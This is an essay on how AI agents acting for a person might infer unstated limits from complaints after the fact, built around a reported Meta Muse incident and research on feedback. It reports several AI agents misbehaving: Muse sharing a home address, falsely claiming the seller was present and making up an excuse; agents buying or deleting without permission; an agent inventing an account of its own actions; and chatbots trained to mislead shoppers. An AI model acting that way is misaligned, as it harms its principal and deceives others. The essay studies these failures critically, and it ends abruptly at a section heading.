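# Learning a principal's side constraints from objections made after an AI delegate has acted

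## Delegates, mandates and limits that nobody stated

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates, buys or sells for a person, called the principal. Most current delegates are large language models connected to the principal's email, messages, browser and perhaps a payment card. The counterpart is the other party to the deal, which may be a private buyer, a firm or an AI agent working for someone else. The mandate is what the principal told the delegate to achieve and allowed it to do, for example "sell my keyboard and answer anyone who asks about it".

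No mandate lists everything the principal would refuse. Someone who asks a friend to sell a keyboard does not add that the friend should not invite a stranger round at night while nobody is home, because the friend already knows. An AI delegate may not know, and the principal's complaint afterwards is then often its first evidence that the limit existed. Learning from a complaint is harder than following an instruction, because the complaint comes after the delegate has acted and concerns a single case, so the delegate has to work out which other cases it covers.

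### Preferences and side constraints

Someone selling a keyboard usually wants a high price and a quick sale, and will give up some of one for the other. If $60 today suits him as well as $70 next week, a delegate that accepts $62 today has served him well. Both wishes are preferences. He also wants to keep strangers from learning where he lives. If the delegate sends a buyer his home address and gets $80 instead of $70, the extra $10 does not make up for it, and neither would another $10. A side constraint is a limit of this kind on how the delegate may pursue the goal, and a better deal does not make up for breaking it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the term familiar in the 1970s, when he argued that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than being one more goal to weigh.

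Let *u*(*a*) be the worth of an act *a* to the principal, counting price, speed and everything else he would trade off. If the principal has only preferences, the delegate should choose the act with the highest *u*(*a*). If he also has side constraints, let *V* be the set of acts that cross one. The delegate should then rule out every act in *V*, however high its *u*(*a*), and choose the act with the highest *u*(*a*) among the rest.

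Confusing the two in either direction harms the principal. If a delegate treats the complaint about the address as a strong preference, it has in effect put a price on the address, say $20, and will send it again for an offer that is $25 better. A delegate can also mistake a grumble about a low price for a side constraint, and then it will turn down the quick sale its principal wanted.

In the delegate's work, no offer will be high enough to lift the limit on sharing the seller's address. Perhaps any seller would share it for a million dollars, but no keyboard buyer will offer anything close to that. The seller's own agreement does lift the limit. Sellers give out pickup addresses every day without breaking any rule of their own, so the limit they have in mind is closer to "don't give it out before I've agreed to this buyer".

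Principals leave such limits out of the mandate for ordinary reasons. They take some for granted because every human helper they have had already knew them. Other limits concern cases they did not foresee. For example, someone selling through a delegate for the first time would not think to forbid it from telling a buyer that the seller is at home. And a limit may not exist in the principal's mind until the delegate does something that crosses it. A person can sincerely say that any reasonable offer will do, and discover what they meant by "reasonable" only when they read that the delegate accepted half the asking price.

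Having the delegate ask about everything is a poor solution. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorized. That design requires somebody to decide in advance which actions are sensitive, and a principal with an unstated limit has not done this.

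A violation is an act by the delegate that crosses a side constraint, whether or not anyone had stated the constraint. The principal may respond in several ways, which carry different information. An objection is any complaint about an act the delegate has carried out: "You gave that man my address!" A correction is an objection in which the principal also says what the delegate should have done or must do next time: "You gave that man my address. From now on, ask me first." A regret report is a statement by the principal, made once they know the results, that they wish the act had not happened: "He never turned up and I lost a better buyer, so I wish you hadn't accepted." A regret report need not indicate a violation, since in that example the delegate may have stayed well within its mandate and had bad luck.

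### The Muse Marketplace case

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse, the personal agent that Meta had introduced that month, handle the listing. According to *Meta Muse AI agent shares man's home address with Facebook Marketplace buyer* (Sataua, 2026), he was testing whether the agent could spare him some bargaining.

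Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays an account of the exchange that The Guardian published on September 28. On the Saturday, a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and got an immediate yes. He and Muse agreed on a price that was low by Robb's account, and Muse sent him an address in Toronto. Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. Several hours later he arrived at the apartment building with his wife and daughter.

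Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Usman reached the building around 9:15 in the evening and wrote several times. At 9:27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to him from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. According to the Guardian, the apology claimed that Robb had "got tied up", which was also untrue, because he had not known that anyone was coming. The clock times come from a message that Muse wrote to Robb, which Robb posted as a screenshot.

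Robb learned of all this late that night from Muse's message. He says Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. "Just found out it told people my address and agreed a lowball price," he wrote on the social network Threads. He didn't distinguish between the address, which is a side constraint, and the price, which looks more like a preference.

Robb had authorized a good deal. Drawing on Business Insider's reporting, Arntz (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that Robb entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. The Guardian's account, as Bot Mutiny gives it, also describes the permission screen that much of the dispute is about. When Robb asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", expecting Muse to still check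 with him before accepting an offer. He told the Guardian that he never gave permission to share the address with buyers.

According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb later went through the activity with Meta and learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta describes separate checks for some steps, such as sending email and making purchases, but Muse already had permission to send Marketplace replies. Two ordinary approvals, one for a place and one for replies, therefore let Muse invite strangers to the building. Robb says nobody ever asked him about that combination.

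Robb then corrected Muse, telling it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. In the Guardian's report of September 28, again as Bot Mutiny relays it, Robb said he had also forbidden Muse to send anyone his address. Some friends then tested this for him, and by his count five people received the address. This is the most troubling part of the story for anyone who hopes that delegates learn from complaints. But it rests on Robb's word, and how much it proves also depends on details that the account leaves out, such as how he phrased the order and whether "Allow Always" was still switched on when the friends wrote.

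David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that earlier inquiries into similar reports had consistently found that Muse acted on users' direct instructions and asked for permission as it should. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, observed that this did not establish what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots alone could not show that Muse had overstepped a permission. By October 20 Meta had completed its review, and EconoTimes quoted Singleton as saying that it had found "no breach of privacy controls". Meta released the finding only in that statement and does not appear to have published a report on what it examined. Robb says that Meta also intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

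Singleton's finding and Robb's complaint are compatible, because the finding is about the settings and whether Muse acted within them, while the complaint is about what Robb would have refused if anyone had asked him. A delegate can stay within its permissions and still cross a side constraint, in which case a review of the controls will find no violation. This leaves open whether better permission settings, or the law, would give someone in Robb's position any recourse.

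It is unclear whether Muse asked for consent. Singleton's first statement suggested that it normally does. Robb denies that it did, and Muse generated text that matches his account, stating that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" (the pickup location and the automatic replies) and had never asked for consent. That text deserves little weight, because a language model's explanation of its own conduct can be wrong in the same ways as any of its other output.

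Another dispute that week shows how wrong an agent's explanation of its own actions can be. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to reproduce the access on his own Mac and found that the operating system blocked it unless the user had granted permission. He concluded that Muse had made up its initial explanation to Aten. Its confession to Robb may still be accurate, but confirming that would require records of what the agent did.

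Robb and Usman eventually made amends, Sataua reports. The address is out all the same, and no apology recalls it.

### Unrequested actions in the incident record

The largest collection of comparable failures was compiled too early to include Robb's case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, classifies 695 documented incidents in which the interaction between a person and a deployed AI agent broke down. The team took these from two public repositories as they stood on June 17, 2026, and derived 12 failure modes from the incidents. One incident can fall under several modes. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes).

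The most common mode is called a "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated, by reaching further or doing more than the user asked. It appears in 261 of the 695 incidents. In 170 of those, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, while in the other 91 the agent took the lead and acted on its own decisions.

These 91 include the cases Wang and colleagues label unrequested actions, in which the agent turns a request for information into an act with consequences. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. He had not told it not to buy anything, presumably because he didn't think a request to find eggs needed that instruction.

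In another incident from the same corpus, a coding agent from the firm Replit deleted a company founder's production database, although he had placed the agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. Both he and the egg buyer had every reason to object. The egg buyer's objection would give the delegate new information about what he allows, whereas the founder's would repeat written instructions that the agent had already received and failed to obey.

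Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe the reported record and do not estimate how often deployed agents fail in this way. A $31 grocery order enters such a record because a journalist placed it and wrote about it. Thousands of similar orders could meet with indifference or a private complaint, and most delegates would have to learn from those cases.

With that caution, boundary violations make up about 38 percent of the corpus's incidents both at low autonomy, where the person stayed closely involved, and at high autonomy. The researchers also found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect, and the agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of them. A principal who hands over more of the work therefore has less chance to stop the agent before it crosses a limit, and is left to object afterwards.

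### The learning loop

For a limit to get from a complaint into the delegate's later conduct, five things have to happen in order.

1. Act. The delegate does something that crosses the limit. Muse sent Usman the address and agreed to a pickup.
2. Notice. The principal finds out. Robb did so because the pickup failed and Muse reported it. Had Usman taken the address and never come, Robb might have gone on selling things for weeks without learning that buyers were getting it.
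3. Object. The principal complains, and the words have to convey the limit. Robb gave Muse one order about pickups and another about the address. Neither covers the false "I'm here", which he may have minded just as much.
4. Store. The objection has to outlast the conversation in which the principal made it, for instance as a saved note or a changed setting that the delegate will meet again.
5. Apply next time. The delegate has to recognize a new case as one that the lesson covers. The set of counterparts, situations and times to which a limit applies is its scope, and a different buyer asking for the same address a few days later falls within any sensible reading of Robb's.

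If the test with the friends went as Robb told the Guardian, the loop failed at the fourth or fifth step. Muse may never have saved the order, or it may have saved it and sent the address anyway, because the reply template still contained the address and the standing permission still allowed the template to be sent. Robb could not have told which had happened from what he could see, and the two failures need different fixes.

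## What an objection reveals about the limit behind it

The objection "Never do that again" doesn't specify what the principal objects to. While selling a keyboard, Muse answered a stranger, agreed to a low price, sent an address, arranged a pickup and claimed that Robb was there. If Robb reads about this afterwards and sends that objection, he may object to any one of these acts. He may instead object to two of them together. Perhaps he lets Muse give buyers his address and arrange pickups, but not for an evening when he is out. Or he may accept what Muse did and be annoyed about losing the sale.

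Developers who train agents on users' feedback have the same problem. According to *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), such feedback often comes late and covers a whole piece of work, for instance when a reviewer approves it, so it is unclear which steps were responsible.

### Reasoning back from the objection

People make this kind of inference all the time. *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues, gives the example of a student group that gets a failing grade. One member, Andrew, blames George more than Amanda, and a listener who knows nothing else will conclude that George didn't try very hard. On their account, the listener has a rough model of how conduct leads to blame (less effort, more blame) and uses Bayes' rule to infer the conduct from the blame. Models built this way accurately predicted what participants inferred from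 praise in one experiment and from blame in another. The participants were outsiders judging hypothetical situations, and Davis and colleagues allow that they may have used mental shortcuts instead of Bayes' rule, but a delegate can do the calculation either way.

Let *L* be the hypothesis that an act crossed one of the principal's limits, and *O* the fact that he objected. Bayes' rule gives the chance of *L* once the delegate has heard the objection:

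P(*L* | *O*) = P(*O* | *L*) × P(*L*) / [P(*O* | *L*) × P(*L*) + P(*O* | not *L*) × P(not *L*)]

P(*L*) is the delegate's estimate, before any objection, of the probability that it has crossed a limit. P(*O* | *L*) is how often the principal objects when the delegate has crossed one. P(*O* | not *L*) is how often he objects when it hasn't, whether from a bad mood, a misunderstanding or a disappointing result.

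The numbers in this example are invented. A delegate cuts the asking price and estimates a 0.3 probability that this crossed a limit. Its principal objects with probability 0.9 if the cut crossed a limit and 0.1 if it didn't. If the price cut was the delegate's only action, an objection raises the probability that it crossed a limit from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

Now suppose the delegate also sent the seller's home address, which has a 0.6 chance of crossing a limit, and falsely told the buyer that the seller was home, which has a 0.5 chance. These chances and the price cut's 0.3 are independent. The principal objects with chance 0.9 if the delegate crossed any limit and 0.1 if it crossed none. The chance that it crossed none is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the overall chance of an objection is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788. After a bare objection, the chance that the price cut crossed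 a limit is 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.788, or about 0.34. The table gives the figures for all three acts, both after a bare objection and when the principal says a little more.

| Act | Before any objection | "Never do that again" | "You gave him my address!" | "Never do that again, though the address was fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Address sent | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0 |
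| False claim to be home | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The bare objection multiplies each act's probability of having crossed a limit by 1.14, so the acts keep their order and the delegate learns almost nothing about which one to stop. It does learn that something went wrong, since the chance that it crossed no limit falls from 0.14 to under 0.02. The problem gets worse as deals involve more acts. If a deal contained twenty acts, each with an even chance of crossing a limit, a bare objection would leave each act's probability at almost exactly 0.5.

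The principal can fix this by naming the act he objects to. The column for the address complaint is based on a 0.9 chance that he complains about the address if sending it crossed a limit and a 0.1 chance if it didn't, whatever he thinks of the other two acts. The probability that sending the address crossed a limit then rises to 0.93, and the probabilities for the other two acts don't change. It also helps if he rules out an act. If he says the address was fine, suspicion shifts to the price cut and, more strongly, to the false claim.

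A delegate could also wait for more evidence. Suppose that in its next deal it sends the address but doesn't cut the price or claim that anyone is home, and the principal objects again. The probability that sending the address is off limits rises to about 0.95, and the probability that cutting the price is off limits falls back to 0.31. But a second stranger now has the address, and the delegate could have learned as much by asking the principal one question.

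The independence assumption is the weakest part of the example. Someone who minds strangers having his address probably also minds the delegate telling them when he is home, so evidence that he minds one should make the delegate think it more likely that he minds the other. The calculation also leaves out objections to combinations of acts. With three acts, an objection has seven possible targets (each act alone, three pairs, and all three together), and with ten acts it has 1,023. A delegate could not learn from complaints alone which of 1,023 things its principal dislikes, so it has to rely on its prior sense of what people tend to mind and on the principal's words.

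### Corrections that name the act

In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) built a learner that takes corrections such as "no, do it gently". Their running example is wiping a table, where almonds call for slow, gentle strokes and marker ink for fast, firm ones. Even a correction this specific can have several causes, and Appelgren and Lascarides list three in a short version of the work: the agent did not realize it was wiping almonds, did not know almonds call for gentleness, or believed it was already being gentle.

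A delegate that sends out an address can make the same kinds of mistake. It may not have realized that the pickup location was somebody's home. It may not have known that the seller wants to approve each buyer first, or it may have mistaken a standing permission for that approval. The objection "You gave him my address!" fits all three mistakes, and each needs a different correction.

Appelgren and Lascarides tested how much a learner gains when a correction includes more than "yes" or "no". They ran five trials of 100 situations each. The learner saw a colored shape and chose the speed, energy and direction of a stroke, and a simulated teacher corrected it whenever it broke a hidden rule. When the teacher always gave the whole rule ("when you see red squares do it gently"), the learner made 5 mistakes on average. A learner that used only the "yes" or "no" made 10, and one that acted at random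 made 16. In a second experiment, the teacher left the relevant shape or color out of half the rules, and the averages were 11, 16 and 31, in the same order.

So the content of the corrections prevented about five mistakes in a hundred in both experiments. That probably overstates what the words contribute, because the yes-or-no learner also couldn't generalize from one shade of red to another. The rise from 5 to 11 doesn't measure the effect of vague corrections either, since the random learner also did much worse in the second experiment, which suggests that that experiment's rules were harder to satisfy.

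When the teacher said only "no, do it quickly" about a red square, the rule could still have covered red things, squares, or only red squares. Appelgren and Lascarides point out that no single correction can settle which is right. Similarly, a delegate that receives an objection about one buyer can't tell from that objection alone whether the limit also applies to the next.

If the principal objects without naming a specific action, the delegate can search its log for the likely cause. Researchers call a version of this task failure attribution. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, picked the right step in 43 to 52 percent of short logs, which averaged 9 steps,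 and in 25 to 39 percent of long logs, which averaged 29. The long-log percentages are all consistent with a test set of 28 logs, in which case one log would change a score by almost four points.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result on a larger scale. Human annotators marked the first mistake in real agent runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six models found it in 26.8 percent of the software engineering runs and 32.3 percent of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the team trained for this task outperformed all six, so training can improve this skill.

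On the other side, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on one benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". That result may be the more relevant one for a marketplace sale, which is a short run by a single agent, but the benchmark's errors were planted. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), cues in the benchmark let simple predictors match or beat an older model, GPT-4.1, without checking one step against another. Natural mistakes come without such cues. In all these tests, the task also determines what counts as a failure, whereas a principal's unstated limit does not appear in the log. Even a delegate that found errors perfectly could reread the whole conversation with Usman and still not know whether Robb minded the false "I'm here".

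### Objections as messages

People seem to mean a complaint as a comment on a particular action, though the simplest way to train a learner on complaints is to treat each as a penalty and have the learner keep the total low. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, participants trained a virtual animal in two experiments, and a model in which they were commenting on particular actions fitted their feedback better than one in which they were handing out rewards to be maximized. People on the receiving end also treat punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the message across.

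A delegate that records an objection as a penalty is again treating the act as something a large enough benefit could justify. It will also treat a shouted complaint about a typo as more serious than a quiet one about an address.

How much people learn from a message depends on who sends it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) argue in *What people learn from punishment* that people who watch an authority punish somebody draw conclusions about the act and the authority's motives at the same time. Their Bayesian model reproduced these joint inferences in three experiments with 1,254 participants. Participants interpreted the punishments differently depending on their prior beliefs about authorities, and the model predicted that seeing more punishment could make their beliefs diverge further.

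In the terms of the earlier example, a touchy principal has a high P(*O* | not *L*). If he objects six times in ten when nothing is wrong, a complaint about a lone price cut raises the probability of *L* from 0.3 to only 0.39, against 0.79 for the more even-tempered principal. The arithmetic is sound, but a delegate that starts out believing its principal complains about everything will also discount the objections that do reflect a limit, and will then find little reason to change its mind about him.

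### Conduct and results

Bad results make people object to conduct they would otherwise accept. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but, if successful, would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The same students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

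In medical cases, participants might think the doctor knew something they didn't, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave lower ratings to people who had taken the certain money if the gamble would have won.

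The fifth experiment is closest to delegation. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them. A red card paid them $20 each, and a black card paid nothing. The classmate drew once from an ordinary deck, which was half red, and once from a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them, and how much they would pay or want to be paid for it.

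When a classmate drew from the mystery deck first and won both times, 13 students became more willing to hand over the decision and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had chosen better. Both classmates left the mystery deck after the first draw, but the loser had drawn a black card, which is a reason to leave, while the winner had drawn a red card, which is a reason to stay.

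The first experiment had only twenty students, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings of the decision differed between good and bad outcomes by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original, where participants could remember and repeat their earlier answers. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. A principal can therefore sincerely believe that he is judging the delegate's conduct when his judgment also depends partly on the delegate's luck.

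Memory makes matters worse. Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who know how something turned out overestimate what they would have known beforehand, largely without realizing it. A principal whose buyer never came will feel that anyone could have predicted it from the buyer's messages.

This changes how much evidence an objection provides. Suppose that after a bad result the invented principal objects half the time even when the delegate has crossed no limit, rather than the usual one time in ten. His complaint about the lone price cut then raises the delegate's probability for the limit from 0.3 to about 0.44. A delegate that ignored the result and used the usual rate would arrive at 0.79, and might stop offering discounts because one buyer didn't show up.

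Baron and Hershey say when it is reasonable to judge a decision by its result. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. People can also learn from results how likely those results are in similar cases. Principals often don't know what the delegate knew, because they see the failed sale before the messages that led to it, but the delegate can show them those messages.

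The delegate can also ask directly, "Would you have minded if he had turned up and paid?" If the answer is no, the complaint expresses regret about a risk that went wrong. Rahman and colleagues applied the same principle in their annotation, counting a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.

### What hindsight adds

Feedback given before the results are known can be misleading. Many chatbots learn from ratings that people give straight after a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for raising hopes. For example, a shopper who has just been told that a television has 8K resolution gives the chatbot a high rating, and learns only after buying the television that the claim was false.

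Liang and colleagues trained small open models as chatbots to advise shoppers, who could not see the product features that the chatbot could. Some models learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and others from ratings given after the shopper had decided and seen a simulated outcome (the "hindsight simulation" of the title). During training, a larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. A purchase with the feature scored the lowest price available for such a product divided by the price paid.

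One Llama 2 model trained with immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its shoppers' actual score fell to −0.71. When the same model was trained with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the actual score was 0.18.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who shopped with one or the other in ten scenarios. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. They also chose whether to keep or return the item, and a return counted as regret.

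| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome was known, the two chatbots received equally good ratings, which did not show that one of them was misleading its customers.

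Liang and colleagues explain the effect by noting that someone who rates before the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Rating afterwards removes the need to predict. They also bound the error that remains when the evaluator sees only part of the future. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the evaluator sees *N* steps ahead. The estimated difference in worth between two ways of advising is then off by at most γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ), where *r*max and *r*min are the most and least that one step can be worth. With γ = 0.9, the possible error is nine times *r*max − *r*min at *N* = 0 and about a twentieth of it at *N* = 50.

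The proof assumes an evaluator whose choices are noisy but follow the real value of what happened. It doesn't account for the tendency, documented by Baron and Hershey, to rate a sound decision lower when bad luck spoils the result. This bias may do little harm in training, because the method averages over thousands of simulated outcomes, lucky and unlucky. A delegate working for one person may have only a single regret report, with no others to average it against.

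The two bodies of evidence are consistent because the people in them learned different kinds of facts afterwards. Liang's shoppers learned that the product lacked a feature, which the chatbot could already see. Baron and Hershey's participants learned where the wheel had stopped, which nobody could have known beforehand. Robb's case is like the shoppers': he learned that the address had gone out and that Muse had told a buyer he was there when he wasn't. His late objection was therefore better informed than any approval he could have given that afternoon. If the buyer had changed his mind on the way over, Robb's annoyance would have taught Muse very little.

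### Limits that form in the act of objecting

A large literature in psychology gives reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that the limit existed before the objection and the delegate only had to find it. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them. Much of this evidence comes from preference reversals, in which many people choose one of two bets but put a higher selling price on the other, although choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order. Simon (2008) reports the view that preferences are "invented rather than found". According to the description of *The Construction of Preference*, a book edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people put their preferences together on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

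A seller may have no view about half-price offers until his delegate accepts one. On a strict reading, the delegate has not violated a limit, because none existed when it acted, so the seller's complaint is a new instruction.

A more useful test is whether the principal would have given permission if the delegate had asked just before it acted. If he would have refused, he already had the limit in the sense that matters to him, even if he had never put it into words, and the delegate crossed it. If he would have agreed, the delegate didn't cross a limit.

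Sometimes the principal's answer would have depended on how the delegate worded the question. A seller might say yes to "Shall I tell him where to pick it up?" and no to "Shall I give a stranger your home address tonight?", though both questions describe the same message. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking changes them. Then there may be no fact about whether the delegate crossed a limit. The principal can still fairly blame the delegate for not asking, or for choosing the wording most likely to get a yes.

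The principal also can't settle the matter by saying he would obviously have refused. Fischhoff's participants misjudged their own earlier state of mind in a similar way, although his experiments were about how likely events had seemed, not what people would have allowed. How the seller handled his own earlier sales is better evidence.

A limit that the principal formed last night binds the delegate in its next sale as much as one he has had for years. The newer limit may be less stable, though, if he formed it because of a single bad evening. The delegate should obey it at once, and can ask him about it again in different words when he is calmer.

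### Telling a limit from a price

The principal may be as angry about a low price as about a leaked address, but the delegate should draw different lessons from the two. Let *c* be the least extra money that would make up for the act in the principal's view. For a side constraint, *c* is infinite. If the act gained $10 and he objected, the objection shows only that *c* is more than $10, assuming it was not a mistake. If he also objects at $25 and $60, *c* is more than $60. No number of objections can distinguish a firm limit from a very large but finite *c*, and the delegate gets each new objection only by doing something else the principal hates.

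The delegate can find out whether an objection reflects a limit or a preference by asking the seller, "Would any better deal have made this all right?" If he replies, "No, you ask me before you give anyone my address," he has a limit. If he replies that half price would have been fine for cash that same evening, he has a preference about price, and the delegate can keep trading it off against speed.

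Baron and Hershey used a scale that makes this distinction. In their second experiment, 41 participants rated how much various factors should weigh in a decision. A score of 30 meant the factor was decisive whatever else was true, and 20 meant it was important but had to be weighed against others. A delegate could offer its principal the same two options. It would do well not to ask right after a disaster, which could skew the answer. In that experiment, the outcome changed how much importance people gave to the arguments for and against a physician's decision, but it had no clear effect of that kind when the patient had decided or in the cases about medical tests, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

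The scoring rule that Liang and colleagues used can turn a limit into a tradeoff when the chatbot is uncertain. Under the rule, a television without the required feature scores −1 however cheap it is, so no discount makes up for the missing feature. But a set at the lowest price with a 60 percent chance of having the feature has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Buying nothing scores 0, so a delegate that maximized the expected score would buy the set and accept a 40 percent risk of crossing the limit.

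A bare objection always leaves a delegate unsure which acts cross a limit, so it can't simply rule those acts out. In the worked example, it puts the probability of crossing a limit at 0.69 for giving out the address and 0.57 for making the false claim. If it weighs these probabilities against the price on offer, it will give the buyer the address for a high enough bid. It can avoid this by doing neither until the principal says which one he meant.

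## When the principal says nothing or says thanks

Most deals end without a complaint. A delegate that changes its behavior only when its principal objects will repeat everything else it did, so in effect it treats silence as evidence of approval. If Usman had collected the keyboard and paid, Robb would probably have thanked Muse or written nothing, and Muse would have given the next buyer the address too.

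A principal who minds an act may still keep quiet. He may never see it, or see it so late that complaining seems pointless. He may be polite. He may also have given up: if five people really did get Robb's address after he had forbidden it, he has little reason to forbid it again. (The law sometimes treats silence as approval, but that decides whether the deal binds him, not whether he minded.)

Software users also usually say nothing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of chatbot users ever give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

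### What silence is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule works for silence as it does for objections. Take the invented figures for the lone price cut again: a prior chance of 0.3 that the limit exists, and a principal who, if he sees the act, objects with chance 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. If *s* is the chance that he sees the act at all, then

P(*L* | silence) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.9*s*) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.9*s*) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.1*s*)]

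| Principal | Chance of the limit after one silent deal |
|---|---|
| Sees every deal | 0.05 |
| Sees half of them | 0.20 |
| Sees one in five | 0.26 |
| Sees none | 0.30 |
| Sees every deal, but objects to only three violations in ten | 0.25 |

If a principal reads everything and complains freely, their silence is strong evidence that a deal broke none of their constraints, but it is almost no evidence if they read only one deal in five, or if they are attentive but hate to complain.

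The mistake grows with each sale the principal says nothing about. If a delegate wrongly assumes that he sees every deal, then after three such sales it will put the probability of the limit below one in a thousand. If he actually looks at a random fifth of his deals, the probability should still be about 0.07 after ten. But people don't sample their deals at random. Suppose instead there is a one in five chance that he reads everything and a four in five chance that he reads nothing. The probability of the limit is then 0.28 after ten sales without a response, slightly higher than the 0.26 after one. Someone who read all ten would probably have complained about something by then, if only by mistake, so the long silence mostly suggests that he isn't reading.

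What people notice also depends on how the deal turned out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily caught defects that made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident. In earlier interviews for the same work, one user admitted not looking at much of what an agent does "unless it is not working". Similarly, when a sale goes through, the principal has no failure to prompt them to look at how the delegate closed it.

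People appear more alert than this in incident reports, but those reports leave out harm that nobody noticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the report made the user's awareness clear, 83 percent of users had noticed the harm immediately, 10 percent later and 8 percent never. The true share of unnoticed cases must be higher. A deleted folder is also easier to spot than an address disclosed in a message to a stranger.

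Even an attentive principal's silence depends on what he thinks it will convey. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment by Cederborg and others in which some trainers were told that the learner would take silence as approval, and others that it would take silence as disapproval. To do well, the learner had to interpret the two groups' silences differently. Trainers also give less feedback as training goes on. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) suggests that they either get tired or adjust their feedback to how the learner is currently doing. A principal who corrected his delegate three times in the first week and not at all in the second may therefore be satisfied or just tired.

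### Thanks for work that failed

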